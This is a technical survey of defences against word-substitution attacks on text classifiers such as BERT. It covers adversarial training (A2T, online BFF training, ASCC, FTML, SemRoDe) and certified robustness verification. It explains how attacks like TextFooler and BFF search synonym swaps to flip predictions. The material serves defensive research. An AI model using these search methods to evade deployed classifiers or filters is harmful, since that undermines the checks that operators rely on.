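In adversarial data augmentation, a defender trains a model, runs an attack such as TextFooler on some of the training texts, adds the altered texts to the data with their original labels, and trains again. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6% on AG News. On the longer IMDB reviews, accuracy rose less, from 10.3% to 19.0% under TextFooler and from 5.8% to 7.4% under BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues consider the method insufficient because the number of possible altered texts grows exponentially with length. If each word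 of a 20-word review has five possible replacements, the review has about 3.7 quadrillion versions.

Formento and colleagues compared augmentation with other defences on several datasets. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

| Training method | BERT, MR | RoBERTa, MR | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.8% | 12.0% | 11.4% | 30.4% |
| Attacked texts added to the data | 11.8% | 21.4% | 18.4% | 51.6% |
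| Attacked texts, with equal weight | 18.4% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 58.4% |
| A2T | 13.8% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 41.6% |
| FreeLB++ | 16.4% | 20.0% | 16.8% | 52.8% |
| SemRoDe, trained on TextFooler's texts | 39.0% | 54.8% | 40.2% | 69.4% |

In the third row, the loss on attacked texts counts as much as the loss on the originals, while in the second row the attacked texts are only a small part of the data.

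Augmentation did not help BERT on MR. The drop from 13.8% to 11.8% is 10 of the 500 test reviews in a single run, so it may be chance. Augmentation helped in the other three columns, and its gain of 21 points on AG News is close to what Li and colleagues found, so the mixed result comes mainly from the choice of dataset.

The datasets differ in the number of attacked texts. Formento and colleagues attacked a tenth of each training set, which gave 850 texts for MR, 6,700 for SST-2 and 12,000 for AG News. But BERT gained only 7 points on SST-2, which had nearly eight times as many attacked texts as MR. Both datasets consist of short pieces of film reviews, so the task probably matters too. A single word can convey the sentiment of a short review, while a news item usually has many words that indicate its topic.

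Some of the added texts may also have the wrong label. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) reports that TextFooler changed "compelling" to "unconvincing" in a favourable review. Training on the altered review as a positive example teaches the model something false. Such errors are more likely with sentiment than with news topics, though nobody has tested whether they explain the result on MR.

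### A2T, and why old examples are not enough

A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", repeats the attack as the model changes. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) describes the procedure:

1. Train the model on the original texts for one pass.
2. Before each of three further passes, attack the current model on randomly ordered training texts until there are enough successful examples, about a fifth of the size of the training set.
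3. Train on the originals and the attacked texts, giving the two losses equal weight.

Training on real substitutions is practical only if the attack is fast. TextFooler runs the model once per word just to rank the words, whereas A2T ranks them all by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings, which takes one forward and one backward pass. A2T then tries up to 20 replacements per word and checks sentence similarity with a smaller encoder. In a timing test, A2T's attack took about a third as long as TextFooler's.

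In the paper that introduced A2T, training with the method reduced TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB, but only from 91.6% to 90.6% on MR. The small change on MR is consistent with the results of Formento and colleagues, who saw no improvement on that dataset.

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* also tested BERT trained with A2T on attacked texts that had fooled ordinary BERT, and the results show why the gain can be so small. The trained model correctly classified 57.6% of TextFooler's old examples on MR and 94.0% of those on IMDB. When TextFooler attacked the trained model itself, it still succeeded on 90.6% of MR reviews and 66.0% of IMDB reviews. Training corrected many of the old errors, but the attack found others among the remaining combinations of words.

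The share of attacked texts that the model classifies correctly after retraining also overstates what the training achieved. Jin and colleagues found that attacked texts often fail against any model other than the one they were made for, so a retrained model may classify some of them correctly even if it is no more robust.

A2T's training examples also don't cover all the changes that attackers can make in these tests. A2T changes at most 10% of the words during training, or two in a 20-word review, while Formento and colleagues let attackers change up to 30%, or six words. In this respect, the poor result on MR is what we would expect if the coverage explanation is right.

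### Attacking the model at every training step

Ivgi and Berant compared offline training, which uses attacked texts generated once against a fixed model, with online training, which generates them at every step against the current model. Each online batch is half original texts and half newly attacked ones. They also tried random substitutions, which require no attack.

Besides TextFooler, they used a new search method called BFF. Unlike TextFooler, BFF keeps a list of the partly altered versions it has already scored, and always continues from the one where the model's confidence in the correct label is lowest. If a series of replacements stops lowering that confidence, BFF can go back to an earlier version.

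On IMDB, they counted a review as correct only if the model withstood both TextFooler and BFF:

| Training method | Accuracy under both attacks | Training time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.2% | 1× |
| FreeLB | 62.5% | 1.8× |
| 12 random versions of each text | 60.1% | 11.5× |
| Offline, TextFooler | 49.0% | 56× |
| Offline, BFF | 54.3% | 60× |
| Online, TextFooler | 67.4% | 58× |
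| Online, BFF | 78.9% | 271× |

Online training with TextFooler took about as long as offline training and produced a model that was 18 points more accurate under attack. Attacking the current model during training therefore seems to matter a great deal. These figures are not comparable with TextFooler results elsewhere, because Ivgi and Berant allowed far fewer replacements. They rejected any that changed the part of speech or made the text much less probable under a language model, and limited changes to 10% of the words. These restrictions made the labels more reliable. People classified 96% of the BFF-altered IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals.

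Even with these limits, an average IMDB review had about 2 × 10⁶⁴ allowed versions, so no training method could cover more than a negligible fraction of them. Training on twelve random versions per review still raised accuracy by 19 points, so the model must have learned something that carries over to combinations it has not seen. An average review has about 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, or some 350 possible single swaps, and the same words recur in thousands of reviews. The random versions therefore probably cover most individual swaps many times.

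Sentences in SST-2 had only 28 allowed versions on average. On this dataset, online training with BFF reached 85.3%, compared with 84.6% for offline training. The small difference fits the coverage explanation, since one round of attacks can find most of the harmful versions in such a small set. But undefended BERT already reached 80.5%, which left less room for any method to improve.

FreeLB's result is harder to explain by coverage. It beat both offline methods on IMDB, even though its perturbations are small and match no real substitution. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the order was reversed. FreeLB scored 55.8% there, and offline training with BFF scored 62.3%.

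Training a model on the right substitutions may still not protect it from an attack that searches through the same substitutions differently. On IMDB, offline training with TextFooler raised accuracy under TextFooler from 70.2% to 77.5%, but accuracy under BFF only from 49.9% to 52.5%. Online training with TextFooler raised these to 84.2% and 69.7%. Training with BFF gave 84.9% under TextFooler and 79.0% under BFF, so training on examples from the stronger search also worked slightly better against the weaker one.

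### Searching the convex hull of a word's synonyms

Attacks on real text are slow because they have to try words one at a time. Dong and colleagues kept the fast gradient steps but replaced the epsilon-ball with a region built from the allowed substitutions. Their method, ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination), searches the convex hull of each word's embedding and those of its synonyms. The hull of two words is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle.

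Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the words' embeddings. If the word at position i has the candidates $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{iT}$, counting the word itself, the shifted vector is

$$\hat v_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\,E(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{u_{ik}}}$$

The numbers $u_{ij}$ can take any value, but the second formula turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The search can therefore adjust them by gradient steps without leaving the hull, so it needs no projection step.

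Most points in the hull still match no word. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty from the loss it maximises, proportional to the entropy of the weights:

$$H(w_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\log w_{ij}$$

The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and greatest when all words share it equally. With "film", "movie" and "picture" as candidates, equal weights give an entropy of 1.10, while weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.64. The penalty therefore steers the search towards points close to a real word such as "movie". After ten steps of this search, ASCC updates the model to classify the original text correctly and to give similar probabilities for the original and shifted vectors.

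Dong and colleagues compared training regions of different shapes on IMDB, using an LSTM, an older type of network than BERT. Under a genetic attack, accuracy was 1.0% without a defence, 20.1% with an L2 ball around each word, 64.7% with a box around the synonyms and 79.0% with the synonyms' convex hull. The L2 result is the best they found with radii from 0.1 to 1. This is strong evidence that the region matters, although the box method also used a different training procedure.

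The entropy penalty also matters. A convolutional network trained with ASCC was 61.6% accurate under PWWS without the penalty and 75.7% accurate at the chosen penalty strength. The hull contains every allowed substitution in both cases, but concentrating the search near real words added 14 points, so accuracy under attack depends partly on which points of the region training visits.

ASCC also changes the word vectors. A point in the hull depends on the embeddings of all the candidate words, so each update can move them all, whereas a ball perturbation is added to one word's embedding without involving any other word. To see how much this contributed, Dong and colleagues froze the word vectors from an ASCC model and trained a new LSTM on them with unaltered texts. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with frozen GloVe vectors. Much of the protection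 therefore came from the new vectors.

ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%. Its hull covers only the words on the defender's list, and in these tests the attackers used the same list. When Li and colleagues gave the defender a different list from the attacker's on AG News, BERT with ASCC was 28.2% accurate under TextFooler, compared with 39.0% when the lists matched.

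### Moving the synonyms together

Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, moved the word vectors deliberately. Their method, Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), leaves the texts unchanged and shortens the swaps by pulling each word's embedding towards those of its synonyms. For a word w with synonyms S and a random sample N of other words, it adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

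$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{w'\in S}\|E(w)-E(w')\| \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\tilde w\in N}\min\big(\|E(w)-E(\tilde w)\|,\,m\big) \;+\; m$$

The first part falls as synonyms move closer. The second rewards distance from other words, but only up to a margin m, set at 70% of the average distance between words before training. Without the second part, words with several meanings would link groups of synonyms into ever larger clusters, and the model could no longer tell them apart.

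Yang and colleagues give that average as 1.48 for BERT. Synonyms are probably closer together than an average pair of words, but the figure supports the earlier estimates of swap length. It is about three times the radius of 0.5 that Formento and colleagues call normal.

After training, the distances between synonyms can be tiny. In one example, "substantial" was on average 0.0004 from a group of its synonyms and 6.69 from a group of unrelated words. A substitution of length 0.0004 would fit inside almost any ball used in training. On IMDB, FTML raised BERT's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 16.6% to 81.2%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only from 92.4% to 91.3%. FTML increased training time by less than a tenth, whereas ASCC took about nine times as long as ordinary training.

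FTML works without training on substituted texts. When Yang and colleagues froze its word vectors and trained the rest of BERT in the ordinary way, the model reached 79.7% accuracy under the PWWS attack, compared with 22.0% when they froze BERT's original vectors. Training inside a norm ball can reduce the slope of the loss, while FTML reduces the distance that a swap moves the input. This result supports the norm-ball argument's claim that long swaps make a model vulnerable, but it also shows that a defender can reduce that vulnerability without training on the regions the swaps used to reach.

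That protection depends on the defender knowing the synonyms. In these tests, the attackers chose replacements from the same synonym sets that FTML had moved closer together in embedding space, with at most eight synonyms per word. Training doesn't pull in a synonym missing from the defender's list, and may even push it away if it is drawn as one of the random other words.

Words that BERT splits into fragments are also a problem, because they have no single embedding to move. Yang and colleagues so added whole words to BERT's vocabulary, nearly doubling it to 59,734 entries. When they added fewer words, for a vocabulary of 43,549, accuracy under PWWS was 64.7% instead of 81.2%.

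### SemRoDe: aligning the features

SemRoDe leaves the embeddings unchanged and explicitly trains the model to produce similar later features for original and attacked texts. A2T training also reduced the average distance between BERT's representations of original and attacked sentences, but as a by-product.

Formento and colleagues first run an attack on a tenth of the training texts. At each training step, the model then processes a batch of original texts and a batch of attacked ones. If H is the set of features of the originals and H′ that of the attacked texts, the loss is

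$$L = L_{\text{class}}(f(X), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}(H, H')$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the original texts. The second is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two groups of points differ, and λ sets its weight. The formula for MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(H,H') = \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{h\in H}[\varphi(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{h'\in H'}[\varphi(h')]\,\Big\|^2$$

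where φ maps each point into a space with many more dimensions. Without φ, the formula would compare only the averages of the groups. It would find no difference between the points −1 and 1 and the points −3 and 3, since both pairs average zero. SemRoDe uses a φ for which the inner product of φ(a) and φ(b) is a bell-shaped function of the distance between a and b:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

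The MMD is then the average of k within the first group plus its average within the second, minus twice its average between the groups. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the example, with σ = 1, it is 0.93.

SemRoDe's MMD term does not use the labels of the attacked texts. This avoids teaching the model wrong labels, but training could also lower the term by moving attacked positive reviews to where original negative reviews lie. Formento and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest aligning each class separately in future work.

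On MR, SemRoDe raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler to 39.0%. It used 850 attacked texts from the same attack whose texts had not helped when added to the training data. If the lack of such texts in training had been the whole problem, adding them should have helped too. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Formento and colleagues froze BERT's first eleven layers only when using SemRoDe, and they do not report the effect of freezing alone.

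The measure of distance also affects accuracy. Replacing MMD with a plain L2 distance gave an accuracy of 8.0%, lower than without any defence. Matching only the covariances of the two groups gave 21.0%, and an optimal transport measure related to the Wasserstein distance gave 28.6%.

### Other words, other searches and other inputs

Formento and colleagues also trained SemRoDe on the texts of one attack and tested it against others. These are the results for BERT on MR:

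| Trained on texts from | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| PWWS | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 38.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| TextBugger | 37.4% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 28.8% |

The choice of training attack made almost no difference. The attacks' candidate sets overlap little, so the model cannot have learned the other attacks' replacements word by word. What it learned applies to word substitutions more generally.

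The transfer was not reliable on AG News. Training BERT on TextFooler's texts protected it against all four attacks, but training on PWWS texts raised its accuracy under TextFooler only from 30.4% to 35.0% and lowered its accuracy under PWWS itself from 56.2% to 45.0%. Formento and colleagues do not explain the failure.

SemRoDe also helped against changes that were not word swaps. On MR, it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 58.8% against attacks that inserted characters into words, and from 36.0% to 51.0% against attacks that inserted punctuation. Ordinary training on TextFooler's texts slightly lowered accuracy in both cases. Under the white-box attack based on HotFlip, SemRoDe raised accuracy from 55.6% to 67.6%.

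SemRoDe lost more accuracy when the attacker changed its search method than when it changed its word list. On MR, accuracy was 39.0% under ordinary TextFooler. It fell to 27.4% under a conventional greedy search, which reconsiders all the positions at each step instead of ranking the words once, and to 28.2% under beam search, which follows several partly altered versions at once. The undefended model scored lower still, at 10.2% and 15.6% respectively. Formento and colleagues conclude that training examples from a single search strategy may be too limited, and suggest training on a wider range of substitutions, in different positions and orders.

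Here Formento and colleagues' results resemble those of Ivgi and Berant, whose models also lost accuracy when attacked with a better search over the same candidates. Unlike Ivgi and Berant, they found no significant improvement from online training, which they tested on MR by generating new attacked texts for every pass. SemRoDe may depend less on new examples because it compares groups of texts rather than correcting each error separately.

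Training on real texts also leaves most of embedding space uncovered, so Formento and colleagues expect SemRoDe to lack robustness to shifted vectors, though they did not test this. Training on replacement words may miss the points between them, just as training inside a ball may miss the replacement words.

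## What a certified radius around an embedding guarantees

A robustness certificate proves that a model makes no errors on a stated set of inputs. Training on shifted vectors or on real substitutions can make errors rarer, but it cannot prove that none are left. If the set is a ball, the verifier (the program that computes the certificate) calculates how far the model's output could move if the input moved anywhere in the ball. It cannot test the vectors one by one because the ball contains infinitely many.

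### From bounds on each layer to a radius

For a classifier with two labels, the margin is the score of the label predicted for the original input minus the score of the other label. The prediction stays the same as long as the margin is positive, so the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the ball. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical verifiers therefore compute a bound that may be lower than the true minimum.

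The simplest method gives each number in the network a range and passes these ranges from layer to layer. If an input lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and a layer doubles it and adds 1, the output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. This is fast, but it doesn't record how the numbers are related. Suppose two neurons both compute x and the margin is 1 + x − x, which always equals 1. If x lies between −0.6 and 0.6, the method treats the two neurons as independent and computes a lowest margin of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. The proof fails although the model's answer never changes. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls such a result a false alarm.

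Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, introduced the first verifier for transformers, the type of network to which BERT belongs. It keeps each neuron between two linear functions of the input, one below and one above. In the example, the two terms in x then cancel and the margin comes out as 1. For a whole model, the verifier ends up with a linear function that is never greater than the margin anywhere in the ball. If that function has slope a and constant b, its lowest value in an L2 ball of radius ε is

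$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(a^{\top}(X+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; a^{\top}X + b - \epsilon\,\|a\|$$

If this value is positive, the verifier has certified the ball and tries a larger ε. If not, it tries a smaller one. It repeats these steps to approximate the largest radius it can certify.

Suppose that at ε = 0.2 the function equals 0.75 at the original text and its slope has length 3.5. The margin is then at least 0.75 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.05, so the proof succeeds. At ε = 0.3 the linear functions must hold over a wider region, so they fit the network less closely. If the function now equals 0.7 at the original text and its slope has length 4, the lower limit is 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 and the proof fails. The certified radius is therefore between 0.2 and 0.3.

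Transformers are difficult to bound because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If q and k each lie between 0 and 1, Shi and colleagues' upper-bound formula gives qk ≤ q. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09, but the bound is 0.9. Liu and colleagues add a second bound, which here is qk ≤ k. It gives 0.1 at the same point but is looser than the first when k is greater than q. The more precise of their two methods mixes both bounds and adjusts the mixture by gradient steps, stopping once the lower limit on the margin is positive.

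### Between the certified radius and the nearest successful swap

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, define the maximal safe radius as the distance from a text's embedding to the nearest point at which the model's answer changes. If ρ is that distance, r is the certified radius and u is the distance to some altered text that changes the answer, then

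$$r \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; u$$

A certified radius r guarantees that the model's answer stays the same when the embedding moves by a distance of r or less. An attack that succeeds with a word swap longer than r is consistent with this guarantee. A change of answer within r would refute the certificate and mean that the verifier had a bug. Swaps longer than r may also leave the answer unchanged.

The certified radius r can be smaller than u, the distance to the nearest successful swap, for two reasons. The verifier's bounds may be loose, which makes r smaller than ρ, the distance to the nearest point where the answer changes. That point may also correspond to no text, which makes ρ smaller than u.

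The second possibility is behind a proposition by La Malfa and Kwiatkowska about the full ball and the discrete ball, which contains only real texts. For a text of l words and a vocabulary V, the discrete ball is

$$\text{D-Ball}_\epsilon(X) = E(V)^l \cap \text{Ball}_\epsilon(X)$$

Robustness on the full ball therefore implies robustness on the discrete ball, but not the reverse. For example, suppose each embedding is a single number, with "good" at 0 and "great" at 0.5. The model answers "positive" for both words but "negative" for vectors between 0.3 and 0.4. If there are no other words nearby, the model is robust to every substitution within 0.5 of "good", yet no sound verifier can certify a radius of 0.3 or more around it. A region with a dent could exclude the vectors classified as negative, but La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that such shapes take a lot of computation and that nobody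 uses them in practice.

A certificate for "the movie was good" can extend to "the film was nice" but not to "an enjoyable thriller", because that phrase has a different number of words.

### Certified radii and real swaps in small networks

La Malfa and colleagues computed a lower bound r and an upper bound u on the maximal safe radius for more than 20 small networks that classified film reviews or news. Some networks used GloVe vectors and others learned their own word vectors during training. The team obtained r from existing verifiers, usually for one word at a time with the rest of the text fixed. To find u, they searched up to 1,000 or 10,000 of each word's nearest neighbours, kept only replacements with a suitable part of speech, and took the distance to the closest one that changed the network's answer.

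They also divided these distances by the diameter of the embedding space, the greatest distance possible within it. This makes results comparable between embedding tables with different scales.

On SST, the collection of film-review sentences from which SST-2 comes, a network with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors had an average certified radius of 0.007 of the diameter. The nearest successful swap was 0.646 of the diameter away on average, about 90 times as far. Taken at face value, this would strongly support claim (e), that a certificate for the ball does not cover substitutions that leave it.

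Most of that gap comes from how La Malfa and colleagues calculated the average. Their search found a successful swap for only 37.4% of words. For the other 62.6%, they entered the full diameter as the distance, which accounts for 0.626 of the 0.646 average. For the words that did have a successful swap, the average distance was about 0.054 of the diameter, roughly seven times the certified radius.

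Even the factor of seven may understate the gap for vulnerable words. The certified average also includes words that no swap could exploit, and these probably have larger radii.

Many of the swaps were not synonyms. Replacing "art" with "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art" changed the answer from positive to negative. In a search that allowed several changes, replacing "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently" in "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre" changed the answer to positive, which is arguably right for the new sentence. If the search had allowed only true synonyms, the nearest successful swap for any given word, if one existed, would have been at least as far away.

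The certified radius also shrinks as the attacker is allowed to change more words. On AG News, a network with the same type of GloVe vectors had an average certified radius of 0.040 in the L-infinity norm when the attacker could change one word, 0.020 for two words and 0.008 for five. The usual benchmark lets attackers change up to 13 words in an average news item.

### A ball that contains the whole vocabulary

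For some words in IMDB reviews, La Malfa and colleagues certified a radius larger than the diameter of the embedding space. In one example, the network had learned its own embeddings, which had only ten dimensions. The certified radius averaged 2.13 over the words tested and varied widely from word to word, while the diameter was 3.16. Where the radius exceeds the diameter, the ball contains all 88,587 words in the vocabulary. The certificate then guarantees that no single-word swap at that position changes the prediction, whether or not the replacement is a synonym.

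No single-word swap can leave the certified ball here, so this is a counterexample to any version of the norm-ball argument in which a ball cannot cover word substitutions. Claim (e) still holds because it applies only to swaps that leave the ball.

The conditions were favourable, though, because long reviews contain many words that point to the same answer, so a single word rarely decides it. On the short sentences of SST, the certified radius averaged only 0.141 of the diameter with 10-dimensional embeddings and 0.002 with 100-dimensional ones. BERT uses 768 dimensions per token. The IMDB network was also only 79% accurate.

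Robustness to every possible replacement of a word is not always desirable. A model with this guarantee would give the same answer if "terrible" replaced "wonderful". This is reasonable in a long review full of other praise, but if the review's verdict depends on that word, the model would be certain to misclassify one of the two versions.

### Certified radii for transformers

Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison for transformers but searched more thoroughly for swaps. For each position in a text, they tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded the closest one that changed the model's answer. Their models had one to three layers and learned their embeddings from scratch, on SST or on Yelp business reviews. The table gives L2 distances for single-word changes, averaged over ten correctly classified texts of at most 32 words for each model.

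| Data and layers | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the answer | Radius as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, one layer | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, two layers | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, three layers | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |
| Yelp, one layer | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, two layers | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, three layers | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

For the one-layer SST model, the certified radius was more than two thirds of the distance to the nearest word that changed the model's answer. A swap just outside the ball therefore did not necessarily change the answer, and the ball may have contained some harmless replacements. But the table gives distances only to words that change the answer, so it does not show how many other words were inside the ball.

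As the models got deeper, the distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changed, but the certified radius fell by a factor of 2.6 on SST and 6.7 on Yelp, probably because the verifier's errors build up from layer to layer. The build-up was far worse when the verifier used simple ranges instead of linear functions, with the average radius on SST falling from 0.00027 for one layer to less than a billionth for three.

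Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They ran their verifier and Shi and colleagues' verifier on the same models and texts, with L1 balls around one word's embedding at a time. (The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.) The two verifiers certified similar radii for one-layer models, but the new verifier's radius was up to 3.6 times as large for six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. The maximal safe radius depends only on the model and the text, so the older verifier must have certified less than a third of it in the most extreme six-layer cases.

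Another verifier, DeepT (Bonaert and colleagues, 2021), represents the possible inputs as a zonotope, the set of points formed by adding several fixed vectors to a centre, each vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Quantities that depend on the same number stay linked, so a term such as x − x cancels. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), DeepT also uses the constraint that the softmax outputs, which are the weights in an attention layer, add up to 1. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, report that DeepT certifies larger radii than the verifier by Shi and colleagues and can handle much larger networks.

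A tighter verifier can raise the certified radius only as far as the maximal safe radius, which is a property of the model. Liu and colleagues write that certification removes the concern about synonym attacks within the certified region. This is correct, but the benefit depends on which synonyms are in that region, and a larger radius alone does not establish which ones are.

Certificates also tend to be weakest for the words that attackers try first. Using a one-layer model, Shi and colleagues ranked the words in 100 SST sentences by certified radius relative to the length of the word's embedding. On a scale of human sentiment ratings from 0 for neutral to 2 for very positive or very negative, the words with the smallest radii averaged 0.57 and those with the largest averaged 0.01. In a similar test on Yelp reviews, the words with the smallest radii included "terrible", "great" and "perfect",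 while those with the largest were mostly full stops and words like "the". Attacks such as TextFooler start with the words that most influence the model's prediction, so an average radius over all positions probably overstates the protection at the positions they target.

Changing two words instead of one roughly halved the certified radius. For the three-layer Yelp model, it fell from 0.072 to 0.035, although the two-word test used shorter texts. Each changed word had its own ball in these tests, so the drop did not come from splitting one radius between two words. Shi and colleagues did not try to certify BERT itself, which they considered too difficult to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

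### The embedding gap

A developer can get a high success rate from a verifier by choosing a very small ball. Casadio and colleagues argue that such results can be mathematically sound but practically useless because of the "embedding gap", the mismatch between regions of embedding space and the sentences those regions are supposed to represent. They measured this gap with two metrics. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier succeeds. Generalisability is the share of new sentences with a similar meaning whose embeddings fall inside the regions, whether or not the verifier succeeded there.

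In the experiments, a separate model, Sentence-BERT, turned each sentence into a single vector, and a small classifier took a 30-number version of this vector as input. The certificates cover only the classifier, so nothing limits how far Sentence-BERT moves the vector when someone changes a word.

Casadio and colleagues used two datasets. One contained variations on the question "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot may be legally required to answer truthfully. The other contained medical questions, which a chatbot may need to recognise to avoid giving harmful advice. They put a cube (an L-infinity ball) around each relevant training sentence, then generated 144,500 altered robot questions and 11,209 altered medical questions by adding typing errors, deleting or reordering words and making similar edits. The medical set also included machine-written paraphrases.

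| Region around each training sentence | Robot questions: regions verified | Robot questions: new sentences inside | Medical questions: regions verified | Medical questions: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around edited versions of the sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

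For the medical questions, the verifier succeeded on almost all the small cubes, but they contained only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. Cubes ten times as wide contained more than a quarter of the sentences, but the verifier rarely succeeded on them.

The trade-off was partly due to the verifier. The figures in the table come from ERAN, which uses approximate bounds and can fail to verify regions that are robust. Casadio and colleagues repeated the test with Marabou, a slower verifier that in principle always finds either a proof or a counterexample. For the wider cubes, switching to Marabou raised the share of verified regions from 5.00% to 37.96% for medical questions, but only from 0% to 1.79% for robot questions. Adversarial training inside the wider cubes raised these shares further, to 62.57% and 18.46%.

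The boxes in the last row of the table have different widths in different directions. Each box is just large enough to hold a sentence and several edited versions of it, made with word-level edits for the robot questions and machine paraphrasing for the medical questions. The boxes for the robot questions had about the same average volume as the wider cubes, yet they contained more of the new sentences and the verifier succeeded more often. So the shape of a region matters as well as its size. The comparison somewhat favours the boxes, because the new sentences came from some of the same kinds of edits that determined the boxes' shape.

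With the medical boxes and adversarial training inside them, Marabou verified 82.24% of the regions. Adding edited sentences to the training data, without adversarial training, made the regions harder to verify.

These percentages do not carry over to word substitution attacks on BERT. Unlike word vectors, whole-sentence vectors have no known minimum separation, so Casadio and colleagues had to count the sentences in each region. One advantage of using a single vector per sentence is that texts of different lengths can lie in the same ball.

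A verified region can also contain sentences that don't belong to its class. Casadio and colleagues used a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", among other results. This rephrasing drops the question of whether the user is talking to a human. If its embedding fell inside a verified region for robot questions, the certificate would guarantee that the classifier mislabels it as a robot question.

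## Certificates that cover sets of words or edits

A certificate can also be based on the changes an attacker may make to a text, rather than on a distance in embedding space. For example, the defender lists the allowed replacements for each word and proves that no combination of them changes the model's answer. The proof covers every listed swap, however far it moves the input in embedding space. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and for which it is proven that no allowed change alters the answer.

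### Boxes around a word's candidates

Checking every allowed text one by one is rarely possible. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed at most eight replacements per word, and the median IMDB review still had 10³¹ versions. They instead used interval bound propagation (IBP), the simple method of passing ranges from layer to layer. For an L-infinity ball, every entry of the embedding starts with the range ±ε. Jia and colleagues started from the word's candidates S and took the lowest and highest value in each coordinate j:

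$$l_j = \min_{w\in S} E(w)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w\in S} E(w)_j$$

These ranges form the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains every candidate.

An invented example in two dimensions shows what the box adds. Let "film" lie at (0, 0), "movie" at (1, 0.8) and "picture" at (0.6, 1). Both coordinates run from 0 to 1, so the box is a square of area 1. The convex hull of the three words is a triangle of area 0.26, so about three quarters of the box lies outside it. Suppose the model's margin at the point (a, b) is 0.5 + a − b. The margin is 0.5 for "film", 0.7 for "movie" and 0.1 for "picture", so no swap changes the answer. IBP takes the margin at the centre of the box and subtracts the most that each coordinate could take away:

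$$0.5 - (0.5 + 0.5) = -0.5$$

The proof fails because of the corner (0, 1), where there is no word. The hull would avoid this error, but Casadio and colleagues point out that computing exact hulls is infeasible in high dimensions.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, passed every text with a single change through the network's first layer before drawing a box around the results. In the example, which has one layer, this gives a lowest margin of 0.1, so the proof succeeds. In a deeper network, the boxes at later layers still include points that no allowed text produces.

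Huang and colleagues also dealt with attackers who may change only a few words. A box around the whole text includes versions in which every word changes at once, which such an attacker cannot produce. For up to k changes, they took each text with one change, moved its embedding k times as far from the original, and used the convex hull of the resulting points. The hull contains the embedding of every text with k changes because that embedding is the average of k of these points.

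IBP proves almost nothing about a network not trained for it. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of IMDB reviews for an ordinary convolutional network. They therefore trained the network to reduce an upper bound on its loss over the whole box, gradually widening the boxes during training. Certified accuracy rose to 74.2%, while accuracy under a genetic attack was 75.0%. True accuracy under the worst allowed substitution must lie between the two, so the certified figure was nearly exact for this network. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

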